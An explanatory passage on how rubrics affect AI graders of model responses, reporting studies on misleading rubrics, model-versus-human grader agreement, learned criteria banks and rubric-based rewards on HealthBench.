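A bad rubric can be worse than none. If a rubric for the lunch prompt covered only whether the message was short and friendly, it would steer a grader towards B, even one that would have noticed the wrong share without the rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured this on pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Two small models each wrote five rubrics per pair, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. For the 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric, the models chose the right response this often:

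| | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random rubric of its own | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-rated rubric | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-rated rubric | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred response from the other, so it isn't surprising that high-rated rubrics led to more correct choices. But low-rated rubrics made both models less accurate than they would have been with no rubric.

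C2 trains the grader to reject misleading rubrics. The researchers generated 16 rubrics for each pair of responses with a known winner, and labelled a rubric helpful if it moved the model towards the right verdict and misleading if it moved it towards the wrong one. They used these labels to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to assess whether a rubric is helpful before using it. If the second model rejects the rubric, it judges the responses without one.

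Average accuracy over four tests rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, compared with training on the same preferences without rubrics. Qwen3-8B did as well with these rubrics as with rubrics from a model four times its size, but Tulu3-8B did far better with the larger model's rubrics, reaching 70.4%.

### Whether people are still needed

Model graders come closest to matching human graders when someone else has already written the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of their three strongest model graders with people who had marked responses to medical and science prompts. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a 0-to-100 measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. Earlier studies found scores in the same range when they compared people with each other, so replacing a second human marker with one of these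 models would probably not lower agreement.

That doesn't make the models as reliable as a careful expert. People agree with each other only to a limited extent, and models may share mistakes that people don't make. The cheaper graders often used in training are also weaker. GPT-4o mini matched the majority verdict of the three strong graders on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and most of its errors were giving credit that the response hadn't earned.

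The evidence is more divided on who should write the criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used RubricBench, a set of 1,147 response pairs with misleading surface features and human-written rubrics. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, chose the right response 59.0% of the time with rubrics it had written and 83.1% of the time with the human ones. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did little better with its own rubrics, reaching 60.3%.

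Sun and colleagues argue that models tend to describe a good response in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", whereas people name what separates two close responses. Their system therefore learns criteria from about 36,000 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. A model identifies what distinguishes the preferred response in each pair, and the results form a bank of about 1,000 criteria. The system learns a weight for each criterion and adds new criteria for pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before seeing any response.

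With these criteria, the grader reached 82.8%, almost the same as with human rubrics. Asking only what makes a good response, instead of what separates the two responses, lowered the figure to 73.5%. Weighting the six criteria equally lowered it to 64.3%.

This is strong evidence that people don't have to write a rubric for every prompt. But the system learned from preferences supplied by HelpSteer3's annotators, so it still relies on human judgement. Human rubrics were still clearly better on safety prompts, at 92.5% compared with 83.8%. RubricBench also consists of unusually difficult pairs. On three broader tests, the system averaged 87.2%, hardly more than the same grader's 87.0% with no rubric. Sun and colleagues did not use the system to train a policy model.

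Gunjal and colleagues did make that comparison, on a smaller scale. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

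Model-written rubrics were about as good as the physicians' rubrics, but only when the model could see a reference answer. Without one, they were barely better than rating each response directly against the reference answer. A project could therefore ask experts to write good answers instead of criteria, though it would still need the experts.

Human and learned rubrics also lead to different mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' test, the two gave different results on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one such pair, a user had asked for a personal statement to be polished. One response gave four suggestions, and the other gave the full revised text. The suggestions ranked higher under the learned criteria because of their clear bullet points. The revised text ranked higher under the human rubric, which required a revised statement rather than an analysis.
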